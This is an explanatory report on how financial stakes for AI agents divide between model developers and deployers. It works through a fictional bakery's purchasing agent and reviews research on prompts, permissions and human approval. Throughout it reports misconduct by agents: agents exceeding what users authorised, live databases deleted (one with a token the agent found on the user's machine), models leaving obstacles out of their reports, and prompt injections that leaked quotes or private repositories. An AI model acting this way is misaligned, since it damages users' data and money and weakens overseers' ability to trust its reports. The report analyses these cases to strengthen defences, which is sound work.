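# Who Pays and Who Controls: Model Developers, Deployers and Forfeited Stakes for AI Agents

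## The parties, the stake and the division of control

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software, such as an email account, a database or a payment system, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. Businesses use agents to process refunds, screen job applications, write code and order supplies. An agent that goes wrong can cost other people money. One proposal is to make the business behind the agent put up a sum beforehand, called a stake, and lose some or all of it if the agent breaks agreed rules. Some blockchains already require stakes from the operators of the computers that run them, and some designers now want to do the same with AI agents.

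The business that puts an agent to work, the deployer, often uses a model trained by another company, the developer. Usually only the developer can retrain that model, so the deployer may pay for a failure that began in training. How much this matters depends on what the deployer can change on its own.

### The parts of an agent

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to the text it receives. Developers set the weights by training. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an expense claim. A model on its own can read the receipt, but to file the claim it needs tools, which are programs it can call, such as the company's expense software. It also needs a harness, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines as the software scaffolding around a model. The harness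 gives the model its task, then runs the model's tool calls and returns the results until the task is done.

The harness also supplies the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any task. In the expenses example, these might tell the agent to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. Credentials are the passwords, access keys and payment authorisations that make the tools work, so an agent without the key to a bank account cannot pay anyone, whatever its instructions.

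Large models need specialised servers, so most businesses send their requests to the developer or a cloud company, which runs the model and sends back the output. The customer of such a hosted model never receives the weights. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so a business can run these open-weight models on its own machines.

Anthropic argues that an agent's behaviour depends on all these layers together, since a careless harness or an overly permissive tool can undo the benefits of a well-trained model. This description is correct, although a developer has an obvious interest in it because it spreads responsibility. EU law also distinguishes between layers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a company builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model, the law regulates the model and the system around it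 separately. Each has its own provider with its own duties, and the two providers may be different firms.

### Who controls which part

Sometimes the developer runs the agent itself. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic with its programming agent, Claude Code. The customer decides which files and accounts to open to the agent, but one company trains the model, writes the harness and runs the service. If that company posted the stake, it would pay for any forfeiture and could also retrain the model.

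Many other businesses build on a hosted model. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives two examples: Trellix, a cybersecurity firm that uses Claude to investigate security issues, and Block, a financial services company whose agent lets non-technical staff query its data systems in ordinary language. A firm in this position can write the system prompt, choose the tools and grant the credentials, but it cannot examine the model's internals. The developer decides when to replace the model with a new version.

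A deployer that downloads an open-weight model controls nearly everything in principle. It can retrain its copy, and the developer cannot change that copy remotely. But the model's initial behavior still comes from the developer's training, and a deployer can make little use of its right to retrain if no one on its staff knows how.

| Part | Developer runs its own agent | Deployer uses a hosted model | Deployer runs an open-weight model |
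|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer, apart from any fine-tuning service it sells | Developer trains the original; deployer can retrain its copy |
| Hosting | Developer | Developer or a cloud company | Deployer, or a server company it hires |
| System prompt | Developer, with additions from the customer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Tools | Developer offers them; customer switches them on | Deployer | Deployer |
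| Credentials | Customer | Deployer | Deployer |

The table leaves out the agent vendor, which takes a developer's model and adds the harness. Many businesses buy their agents from such vendors instead of building them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Thirteen of the 30 were platforms for automating business tasks. On one of these, HubSpot's Breeze, the customer fills in templates and decides which actions need approval, while the platform selects the model automatically, and only from OpenAI's. OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer therefore all shape what the agent does. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither platform nor customer fully controls the other's contribution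 or can see into it. By contrast, nine of the 30 agents explicitly let the user pick among models from different developers.

Knowledge of an agent's risks is divided among the parties, as control is. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this division along the supply chain. Its "deployer" is the vendor in this report, and its "user" is the deployer. Developers know their models' limitations and known failure modes but not how customers will use them. The deployer knows the use but may never hear about the failure modes. Some risks arise only from the combination of model and use, so nobody knows of them until the agent is at work. Reed and colleagues would still keep the deployer primarily responsible to a regulator, with the other parties answering for what they contribute.

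### How a stake works

A stake differs from a fine or a lawsuit mainly in timing. Someone else already holds the deployer's money when a problem arises, so nobody has to find the deployer or chase it for payment. The deployer posts the money in advance. If a person or a system later alleges a breach and the decision goes against the deployer, the holder takes some or all of the stake and pays it out.

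*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) spells out each of these steps for a proposed economy in which agents with different owners bid for tasks and work together without any one company in charge. Programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, hold the money and move it according to fixed rules. The design exists as a small prototype, and its sums are illustrative.

An owner posts one deposit to register an agent and another for each task the agent wins. The registration deposit is 1,000 units, about $2.50 in the prototype, and stays locked until the agent leaves with no work outstanding. The task deposit ranges from 150 units ($0.38) for low-risk work to 2,000 units ($5.00) for high-risk work, and the owner gets it back once the work passes verification.

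An allegation can come from software or from people. A monitoring program freezes an agent that strays more than two standard deviations from the behaviour expected under its mandate, or that makes more than 40 tool calls on a single task. Human reviewers can also raise a case from the logs. A freeze is only an accusation, and a panel of human adjudicators can lift it and record it as a false alarm. The panel needs at least five members, and anyone with a link to a participating agent must stand aside.

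The penalty is 50 units for missing a deadline, 100 for failing a task after a freeze, and 500 for running code that does not match the registered version. An agent whose fault causes a whole mission (a set of linked tasks) to fail loses its entire task deposit.

Half of the forfeited money goes to a common treasury and half to an insurance pool, from which honest participants can claim once an adjudicator has confirmed their loss. Existing blockchains that penalise misconduct this way destroy the forfeited money, according to *STAKESURE* (2024), which proposes using it to compensate victims instead. Destroying the money punishes just as hard as paying it to the victim but does nothing to repair the harm. Paying victims, however, also gives people a reason to make accusations.

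How large must a stake be? Ruan and Zhang start from an owner who might profit from cheating. Let *V* be the possible gain, *p* the probability of detection and *r* the fraction of the stake that the owner forfeits when caught. Cheating does not pay if the stake *S* satisfies

*S* × *p* × *r* > *V*, or equivalently *S* > *V* / (*p* × *r*).

With Ruan and Zhang's central estimates, *p* = 0.805 and *r* = 0.33, the stake has to be about 3.76 times the gain. Protecting a task worth $100,000 would take a stake of roughly $376,000. An honest owner gets the stake back and loses only the return the money could have earned, about $52 for one day at 5% a year. The prototype's deposits would deter someone who could gain up to ten cents by cheating, and Ruan and Zhang say that anyone using the design for real money must raise them.

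The money at risk belongs to the agent's owner, who will usually be a deployer. *AgentCity* sets stakes for registration, for tasks and for adjudicators, who post money against their own misconduct, but none for the company that trained the model. It assumes that no model provider has deliberately tampered with its weights, and recommends using several providers in case one has. This assumption does not cover a model that was trained in good faith but is unreliable at the task. Such a model's mistakes look like any other misconduct by the agent, and the owner pays for them.

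This seems to follow from the theory behind the design rather than from an oversight. Ruan and Zhang call their approach "alignment-through-accountability, not alignment-through-training". Each owner answers for an agent, and so has a reason to bring it into line. The formula above fits this approach well, because an owner can decide not to cheat for profit. But when the model makes honest mistakes, a bigger stake gives the owner more reason to want fewer of them without providing the means to prevent them. *AgentCity* is only one design, and another could have the developer put up money too.

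### A purchasing agent with $50,000 at stake

Pellow Bakeries, a company invented for this example, uses an AI agent to buy flour, packaging and oven parts on an online wholesale marketplace. The agent checks stock, asks suppliers for quotes, places orders and pays invoices. Pellow built the agent itself on a hosted model and pays the model's developer directly, at $24,000 a year. Pellow wrote the system prompt, connected the tools and supplied the credentials. The developer holds the model's weights.

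The marketplace requires a stake of $50,000. Its rules forbid an agent to place orders that its owner will not honour, or to pass one supplier's prices to another. If Pellow's agent breaks them, an adjudicator awards the whole $50,000 to the suppliers who suffered, and Pellow has to post a fresh stake. If neither Pellow nor the developer takes any precautions, the chance of this happening in a given year is 20%, and it happens at most once a year. The expected loss is therefore

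0.20 × $50,000 = $10,000 a year.

The harm to the suppliers equals the forfeiture. This assumption is more convenient than realistic, but it makes the penalty match the damage, so any remaining distortion must come from who pays it. All the figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of how often real purchasing agents fail.

Suppose a dishonest seller hides a line of text in its catalogue page, telling any agent that reads it to send over the quotes it has received from competitors. This is prompt injection, an attack in which the content an agent reads contains instructions from an outsider. Pellow's agent obeys, the rival suppliers lose business and the marketplace takes the $50,000. Both Pellow and the developer could have made this less likely, Pellow perhaps by keeping old quotes out of the agent's reach, and the developer by training the model to recognise and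 ignore such text. The stake gives Pellow a reason to do its part, but it gives the developer no direct reason to act unless a contract, a court or the design of the stake passes some share of the loss, *s*, back to the developer. In the starting case *s* is zero, and Pellow bears the full $10,000 a year.

A standard test among lawyers and economists puts the loss on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that this test may favour charging the companies that supply agents, since users may be unable to spot a defect, or to alter the agent if they do. They also give the suppliers' reply that a supplier cannot foresee how customers will use the product and so cannot quantify the risk. Both points apply to Pellow, since it cannot retrain the model and the developer does not know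 about its quote archive.

The developer's training has partly fixed the agent's conduct. Whether a penalty on Pellow, the deployer, can change that conduct depends on how much of the 20% Pellow can remove without changing the weights. The easiest thing for Pellow to change is the system prompt.

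## Instructions: how far a system prompt changes an agent's conduct

Pellow can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, without the developer's permission or help. After losing $50,000, it might add a line such as "Never tell one supplier what another has quoted." The line costs almost nothing, so it would be worth adding even if its effect were small.

### How an instruction acts on fixed weights

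A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point it computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. The probabilities depend on the weights and on all the text so far. For an agent, that text includes the system prompt, the task, the agent's own earlier steps and whatever its tools have returned. A tool call is a string of tokens too, so the probability that Pellow's agent sends a particular message to a supplier is a product with one factor per token:

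*P*(message) = *P*(token 1 | text so far) × *P*(token 2 | text so far, token 1) × …

Adding a line to the system prompt changes the model's input but not its weights. The line has an effect because the developer trained the model to follow instructions, and that training also determines how much the system prompt counts when later text contradicts it. The line can make a forbidden message much less likely, but it can't rule the message out. Removing the randomness from the model's output would help only a little, because each task brings different text, and some of it will lead the model to produce the forbidden message in ways nobody foresaw.

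Small probabilities also add up over a long task. If an agent needs 40 steps to finish a job and has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a rule at each step, it breaks at least one rule in 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ = 3.9% of jobs. An instruction that halves the risk at each step lowers this to 2.0%. Over 500 jobs a year, that reduces the number of jobs with a breach from about twenty to about ten.

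### Some habits move and others hardly do

How much an instruction changes the likelihood of a behaviour varies greatly with the behaviour. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways agents handle everyday tasks into 23 kinds of behaviour, such as when an agent searches the web or how it deals with missing information. For each kind, they instructed two of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models, one with 31 billion weights and one with 12 billion, to do whatever that model normally did least often.

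The requested behaviour became about six times as common on average, rising from 3.6% to 23.0% in the larger model and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the smaller. Both models still did something else more than three-quarters of the time. The results varied widely between behaviours, as six of them show.

| What the instruction concerned | Larger model, without → with | Smaller model, without → with |
|---|---|---|
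| Heavy use of decorative symbols | 16.5% → 98.4% | 3.2% → 96.5% |
| Guidance on next steps | 0.3% → 45.0% | 0.5% → 22.9% |
| Searching the web only after a first full answer | 4.3% → 37.2% | 4.7% → 28.3% |
| Handling of missing information | 1.6% → 11.6% | 1.6% → 1.6% |
| Citing sources throughout | 4.1% → 6.6% | 3.2% → 8.5% |
| Narrating its own progress | 0.6% → 2.7% | 7.6% → 17.4% |

Effort alone does not explain the pattern. Decorative symbols take no extra work, while citing sources throughout requires the agent to find them and track which claim came from where. But narrating progress also takes little work, and it barely changed in the larger model. A deployer probably cannot tell from the wording of an instruction how well it will work.

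Instructions that had a large effect on one model tended to have a large effect on the other (a correlation of 0.91), so a deployer who has tested a prompt on one model has a fair idea of what it will do on a close relative. The experiment was a severe test, because most businesses ask for things a model already does fairly often, and many use larger hosted models that may follow instructions better than these two.

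Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TraceML*, gave a longer set of instructions to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running on the small GPT-5.4-mini model, and could compare its results with those of human experts. The agent had to build prediction models for seven past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a set of data, with twelve hours for each competition.

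In earlier runs, Codex had worked differently from the best human competitors. For example, it spent its time adjusting the mix of models it already had, where humans would add a new one. Yan and colleagues used these differences to write a prompt of about a thousand tokens, in which they prohibited some practices, asked for others and told the agent to check itself every 30 to 60 minutes. The software inserted the prompt at the start and again every half hour. They compared seven runs with the prompt to eleven without it.

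Three behaviours moved to roughly the human level or beyond. Codex cut its fruitless re-mixing about fivefold, gave more attention to combining models, and began making small early edits, which it had almost never done before. Scores improved in five of the seven competitions, and the changes in the other two were within the range of chance. Yan and colleagues also ran a version that kept the half-hourly interruptions but removed the advice. It scored no better than the ordinary prompt in any competition, so the improvement came from the content of the instructions.

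Codex already tested its models on several slices of the data in turn at least as often as the humans did, and asking it to do this more had no effect. When Yan and colleagues forbade it to rely on a single test slice, it stopped doing so entirely, although the best humans still use one about a quarter of the time. The researchers write that a ban tells the agent which way to change but not how far.

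A business with a stake may want that kind of overshoot. Pellow would be happy if its agent never again passed on a competitor's price. The harm would come from whatever else the agent stopped doing. An agent that has begun to avoid mentioning prices might refuse to tell a supplier what Pellow itself is willing to pay, and then it could no longer negotiate.

Codex also rarely returns to an approach it has set aside, and advice may not be enough to fix this. The best humans did so in 9% of the versions where it was possible, while Codex did so once in all its runs. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the agent's lack of a searchable record of its earlier work, and they suggest building one. A system prompt can't provide that record, but a deployer who writes its own harness could add one without changing the model's weights.

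### Rules about quantity and rules about manner

Many system prompts read like a briefing for a new employee, with instructions such as "be polite", "use good judgement" and "do not be pushy". In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) tested how well an agent followed such instructions. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, guided young adults through four days of reflection on their careers. It ran first with students and then, under a rewritten system prompt, with a national sample of Americans. The researchers labelled all 17,930 conversation turns and compared the agent's conduct with its written rules.

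The agent followed rules about quantity fairly well. The students' prompt asked only for concise replies, and 24% of replies had two sentences or fewer. The rewritten prompt set a limit of one or two sentences, and the share rose to 72%. The agent also carried out its scripted endings in nearly every session under both prompts.

The agent followed rules about manner much less closely. The rewritten prompt included an instruction not to be overly agreeable, yet the agent praised or reassured people in 52% of its turns. Excluding brief openers such as "Great", the figure was still about a third. It praised people who had typed a few words about as often as those who had described a hard day. The rewritten prompt also called for "gently challenging" questions, but the agent challenged people in 1.2% of its turns, compared with 1.1% under the students' prompt, which had not mentioned challenge.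 More than half of the participants in the second study were never challenged.

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that someone could check from the transcript, but their own figures show that it didn't always follow those either. The students' prompt told the agent to ask one question at a time, yet it asked several in 39% of its turns. The prompt also required at least fifteen responses from the user in each session, and only 7% of sessions reached that number. The rules about manner may have had some effect, since praise fell from 84% of turns to 52% when the wording became firmer. But the participants changed along with the prompt, so nobody can say how much of that fall the wording caused. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may well follow both kinds of rules better.

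The practical advice still holds despite these doubts. Nepal and colleagues would replace "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one affirming clause per turn, and none in a turn that asks for a decision. They do not promise that the agent will obey the new rule more often, but a deployer can count the breaches, whereas the old rule failed for months without anyone noticing. Rewording may not get the agent to raise challenges at all, so they suggest adding a second model whose only job is to raise one counterargument per session.

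The study also found that participants whom the agent pressed more often to make a decision ended up with more doubts about their plans, even after allowing for the doubts they started with. The pressing may not have caused the doubts, since the agent pressed hesitant people more. But it pressed them because its script told it to, and a deployer can hardly blame the developer's training for harm an agent does by following the deployer's own instructions.

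### Long sessions and repeated instructions

An agent may follow its instructions at the start of a job and drift from them later. In Nepal and colleagues' second study, 82% of replies early in a session kept within the two-sentence limit, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn. Compliance was lowest when the agent had to collect three plans with four details each. One likely cause is that, as the text grows, the system prompt makes up a smaller part of the model's input and the model gives it less weight.

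*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) tested a seemingly obvious remedy, repeating the prompt, in more than 3,500 games with four open-weight models. Three agents played five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a partner but all do better by cooperating. One agent was told to win by any means, including lies, and another was told to value the others' well-being. The researchers measured changes in the third, which had a plain prompt that began by calling it "a competitive game player". Before and after play, it answered yes-or-no questions designed to measure traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others.

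The Machiavellianism score of Meta's Llama 3.3 rose by 36 percentage points over a game with no intervention, and by 45 when the researchers repeated the system prompt before every reply. Its agreeableness score fell by 32 points without the repeated prompt and by 46 with it. The score of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 for willingness to manipulate people fell by 12 points after ordinary games but rose by 8 with the repeated prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b hardly changed on most traits, whatever the researchers did.

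These results do not show that repetition itself is harmful. The repeated text told the agent that it was a competitive player, so repeating it every round might be expected to make the agent's answers more competitive. Chang and colleagues got much better results by adding statements that the model had agreed with before the game, such as ones about treating people with kindness. Llama's Machiavellianism then rose by only 4 points and its agreeableness fell by 6. Across all models and traits, adding the statements worked better than plain repetition in 33 of 40 comparisons. Similarly, Yan and colleagues' half-hourly reminders helped when they contained useful advice and had no effect when they were empty.

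The trait scores are also an indirect measure of conduct, because they come from answers to a questionnaire rather than from the moves the agents made, and models describe themselves poorly. When Song and colleagues asked 14 models how they typically behave, the answers matched the most common observed behaviour in only 51% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing. The experiment still gives a business owner reason to look closely at what a reminder contains, particularly if the system prompt includes a phrase like "get the best price at any cost".

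### Instructions written for a known fault

An instruction is probably more likely to work when it targets a specific failure that somebody has already found, as Yan and colleagues' did with Codex's re-mixing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, have a failure that might suit this treatment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes from the company's safety findings that these models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, an agent might work around a missing file and never mention it. The obvious thing to try is a line telling the agent to report every obstacle.

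The instruction "List every step that failed" would be easy to add. It is specific, and the model can easily follow it because the agent already has the information and can report it in one sentence. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests, but a business that builds an agent on the same models has to hear of it before it can write the instruction. For Pellow, the equivalent failure would be an agent that reports an order as complete when the payment has not gone through. The supplier would ship the flour without being paid, and Pellow would face an accusation of placing an order it would not honour.

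A team of agents may sometimes fail to deal with a problem because no agent has that job and each leaves the checking to the others. A deployer that controls all their prompts could make one agent responsible for safety with a few lines of text, but it would have to test whether the team then caught more problems.

### What Pellow could expect from a new line

The experiments suggest that instructions work best when they name a visible action that the model can take but usually omits. "Treat suppliers fairly" only describes a manner of acting, so Pellow should expect little from it. "Before sending a message to a supplier, check that it contains no other supplier's price" names a step, and anyone can read the messages afterwards to see whether the agent complied. The same approach may help with honest errors. Telling an agent not to order the wrong quantity adds nothing, since it never meant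 to, but telling it to compare the order with the stock count before paying gives it a chance to catch the mistake, unless it misreads the stock count.

The dishonest seller's hidden text is harder to guard against with an instruction. In most of these experiments, the instruction only had to override the model's own habits. In a prompt injection, someone writes text to defeat the instruction and can keep trying different versions. The closest comparison is Chang and colleagues' games, where a malicious player made some models behave worse. Llama's Machiavellianism rose 6 points when all the players had the same plain prompt and 36 points when a malicious player took part. Pellow's new line would probably do more against careless disclosure than against a determined attacker. Denying the agent access to the old quotes would work against both.

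### Testing a change of prompt

The wording of a prompt reveals so little about how the agent will behave that Pellow has to run the agent and count failures. A sensible test uses a copy of the marketplace with invented suppliers, so that no real orders go out. Pellow first writes down what counts as a failure, such as any message to one supplier that contains another's price. It then gives the agent the same tasks under the old prompt and the new one, with the same model version and tools. It should also decide on the number of runs beforehand, because if it stops as soon as the new prompt looks better, the apparent improvement will often be due to chance.

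Suppose that the old prompt fails in 4% of runs and the new one in 2%. With 100 runs of each, Pellow would expect four failures against two. Chance moves such small counts around a great deal, and in about 27% of tests this size the better prompt would show as many failures as the old one, or more. The usual formula for the number of runs needed with each prompt is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

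where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 4% and 2% this comes to 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs with each prompt and 2,280 in all. At an assumed dollar a run, the test would cost Pellow nearly a tenth of what it pays the developer in a year.

| Fall in the failure rate | Runs needed with each prompt |
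|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | about 80 |
| 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| 4% to 2% | about 1,140 |
| 1% to 0.5% | about 4,660 |

Developers can run larger tests. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks and found roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra. A test of that size can detect a drop in the failure rate from one in 500 runs to one in 1,000.

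Even that would not be enough for the failure that costs Pellow its stake. If the agent places 2,000 orders a year, a 20% yearly chance of forfeiture means about one bad order in 9,000. To confirm that a new prompt had halved this rate, Pellow would need more than 400,000 runs with each prompt. It has to fill the test with situations that provoke failures instead. If catalogue pages with hidden instructions fool the agent 40% of the time under the old prompt and 20% under the new one, about 80 runs of each will usually show the difference. This tests only the tricks Pellow thought of. Pellow should also use many different pages, since running the agent eighty times on one page mostly measures how it handles that page.

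Testers then have to judge the results. A program can search messages for prices, but subtler failures need a reader, and most testers now use a second language model for this. The judge's mistakes matter a great deal when failures are rare. If it catches every real failure but also wrongly flags 3% of good runs, the observed rates become 6.9% and 4.9% instead of 4% and 2%, and the number of runs needed roughly doubles, to about 2,300 with each prompt. Having a person check every flagged run removes most of this problem with modest extra work. Nepal and colleagues compared their judging models with two human coders before relying on the models. The coders agreed poorly on what counted as a challenge, which is another reason to prefer rules about things that people can count.

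Pellow should count completed orders as well as failures, because an agent that refuses to discuss prices will pass every test for leaking them. The result holds only for the model version Pellow tested. When the developer replaces the model, the same system prompt acts on different probabilities, so Pellow has to run the test again.

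## Tools, permissions and spending limits

A payment card's spending limit still applies if a new model version makes a carefully tested prompt ineffective. If Pellow's card allows $1,000 a day, the bank refuses a $1,400 payment whatever the model writes, because the bank's software checks the limit. Tool lists, credentials and approvals work in much the same way. They limit the effects of the model's behavior without changing how it tends to behave.

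Agents overstep often enough to make such restrictions worthwhile. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, gave four models 286 tasks in which the user's instructions allowed less than the software did. In one, the user asked the agent to consult a programming forum about an error, and only the wording of the request ruled out posting there under the user's name. Agents went beyond their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and more time to reason made no difference overall. The tasks were based on 44 real cases of overstepping, so the everyday rate is probably lower. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious ones (17.6%).

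| Control | What it prevents | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Actions for which the agent has no tool | The harness, which the deployer or agent vendor writes |
| Narrow credentials | Actions on accounts and data outside the credential's scope | The service that issued the credential |
| Read-only access | Changes and deletions | The service that holds the data |
| Human approval | Actions that a reviewer rejects | The harness pauses the agent; the deployer's staff decide |
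| Spending limit | Payments above a set amount | The bank or payment provider |
| Log | Nothing directly, but it shortens the time to discovery | The harness keeps it; the deployer's staff have to read it |
| Stop switch | Whatever the agent would have done next | The deployer, by ending the program or cancelling its credentials |

### Tools and credentials

If Pellow's agent has tools only for searching catalogues, messaging suppliers, ordering and paying, it cannot delete the company's accounts. Adding a general-purpose tool such as a shell, which runs any command the agent types, removes this protection. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, unrestricted shells and no limits on their tools, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One agent, under pressure to protect a secret, had no tool for deleting email, so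 it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the secret was gone.

Agents also tend to pick a more powerful tool than the job needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found this tendency in most of the well-known models it tested, and it got worse when the weaker tool failed temporarily. Instructions helped only a little after such failures. Developers can train a model to prefer the weaker tool, as Tu and Tu (2026) did in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, but a deployer can simply remove the stronger one.

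The service an agent connects to enforces the limits set by the agent's credential, so the agent can't alter them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent that works on GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. With one common type of access token, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that allowed reading only in the public repository would have prevented this.

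Read-only access alone would not have done so, because an agent that can read a secret may be able to send it on. The danger comes from combining private data, content written by strangers and a way to communicate with the outside world. Parkinson and colleagues build on a rule that forbids an agent to have all three in one session. The dishonest seller's hidden text works only because Pellow's agent has all three: the old quotes, the sellers' catalogue pages and the marketplace's message system.

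Excess access is common because it rarely causes trouble on any given day. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis that found accounts on several cloud services used 1% of their permissions. Access can also remain after it is no longer needed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures, and in 44 of them a permission the user gave for one purpose gradually spread to others. An expiry date on each credential would force someone to review whether the access is still needed.

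*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says the developer should tie an agent's permissions to the current task and check each tool call before it runs. The deployer should set the agent's scope for its own business, and cloud platforms should supply isolated machines for the agent to run on. Pellow built the agent it deploys, so it has both the developer's and the deployer's responsibilities.

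### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company whose software builds apps from plain-language requests, deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was making. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at the time used the same database for previews, testing and live use, so an agent with permission to change test data could also destroy real data. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it by hand. The app was only a demonstration, though heise online puts his loss at around 100 hours of work.

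Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised Lemkin a refund, NDTV reported. Masad also announced separate databases for development and live use, better recovery, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot change the live database and can read only a copy of it. When the user publishes a new version of the app, the agent's changes to the structure of the test database carry over to the live one. Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The agent's changes could therefore still remove live data if the user approves them without reading the warning carefully.

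The second case involved four companies. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose customers are car-rental businesses. The agent was supposed to be working on a test system, but it found an access token on the user's computer and sent a delete command to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

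Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Someone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same command sent by a program took effect at once and made the backups appear deleted too. Railway recovered the data, then extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs, delayed the deletion of backups, and said it would rethink how it presents the choice of token. Tom's Hardware reported that it had seen no comment from Cursor or Anthropic about their part.

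If PocketOS had posted a stake against such a failure, it would have lost it. That penalty would have served some purpose, because PocketOS could have kept the token off that computer or asked for one with narrower permissions. But the most useful fix was the 48-hour delay, which only Railway could introduce. A deployer with money at stake has good reason to ask its suppliers how long it would have to reverse a deletion.

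### Approval by a person

The harness has to control when an agent pauses for approval, because agents are poor judges of when to ask. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted user complaints and found 276 about agents that took serious or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, and 81 about agents that asked needlessly. People probably complain more readily about damage than about a wasted click, so the two errors may be closer in frequency than these counts suggest.

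Suppose that Pellow's agent takes 400 actions a week, including messages, orders and payments, and that a manager spends two minutes approving each one:

400 × 2 minutes = 800 minutes, or about 13 hours a week.

If the manager has to approve only the riskiest 5% of actions, she checks 20 a week, which takes 40 minutes. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that costs $1,040 a year, compared with $20,800 for approving every action. Full approval would cost more than twice Pellow's expected loss of $10,000, so it would not be worth the money even if the manager never made a mistake.

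People spend far less than two minutes on each request, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds each. They blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and approved about 40%, or 32% excluding a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would hardly mind. No one had their own money at risk, and a manager who could lose $50,000 might read more closely. At eight seconds each, Pellow's 400 actions would take 53 minutes a week, and the manager would probably approve a fair number of bad ones.

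Attention may also decline with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Some of the change may be earned trust, because a reviewer who keeps seeing good work has less to object to.

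*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval less often can be safer because reviewers tire. A reviewer will read five requests a day, but given five hundred will keep clicking "approve" and miss the dangerous one. Whether fewer requests are safer depends on how well the harness picks them. Suppose that a fresh reviewer rejects 60% of the bad actions they see and a tired one rejects 40%. A reviewer who checks every action, and so is tired, stops 40% of bad actions. One who checks only the 5% that the harness rates riskiest stops 60% of the bad actions in that group, which is better overall only if the group contains more than two-thirds of all bad actions.

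Fewer requests do not guarantee more careful answers either. Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger. The session was too short to tire anyone, so the result does not refute the argument from fatigue. It does show that people rarely commit themselves in advance, since they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Pellow would do better to settle what it can beforehand, for example by having an ordinary program block any outgoing message that contains another supplier's price.

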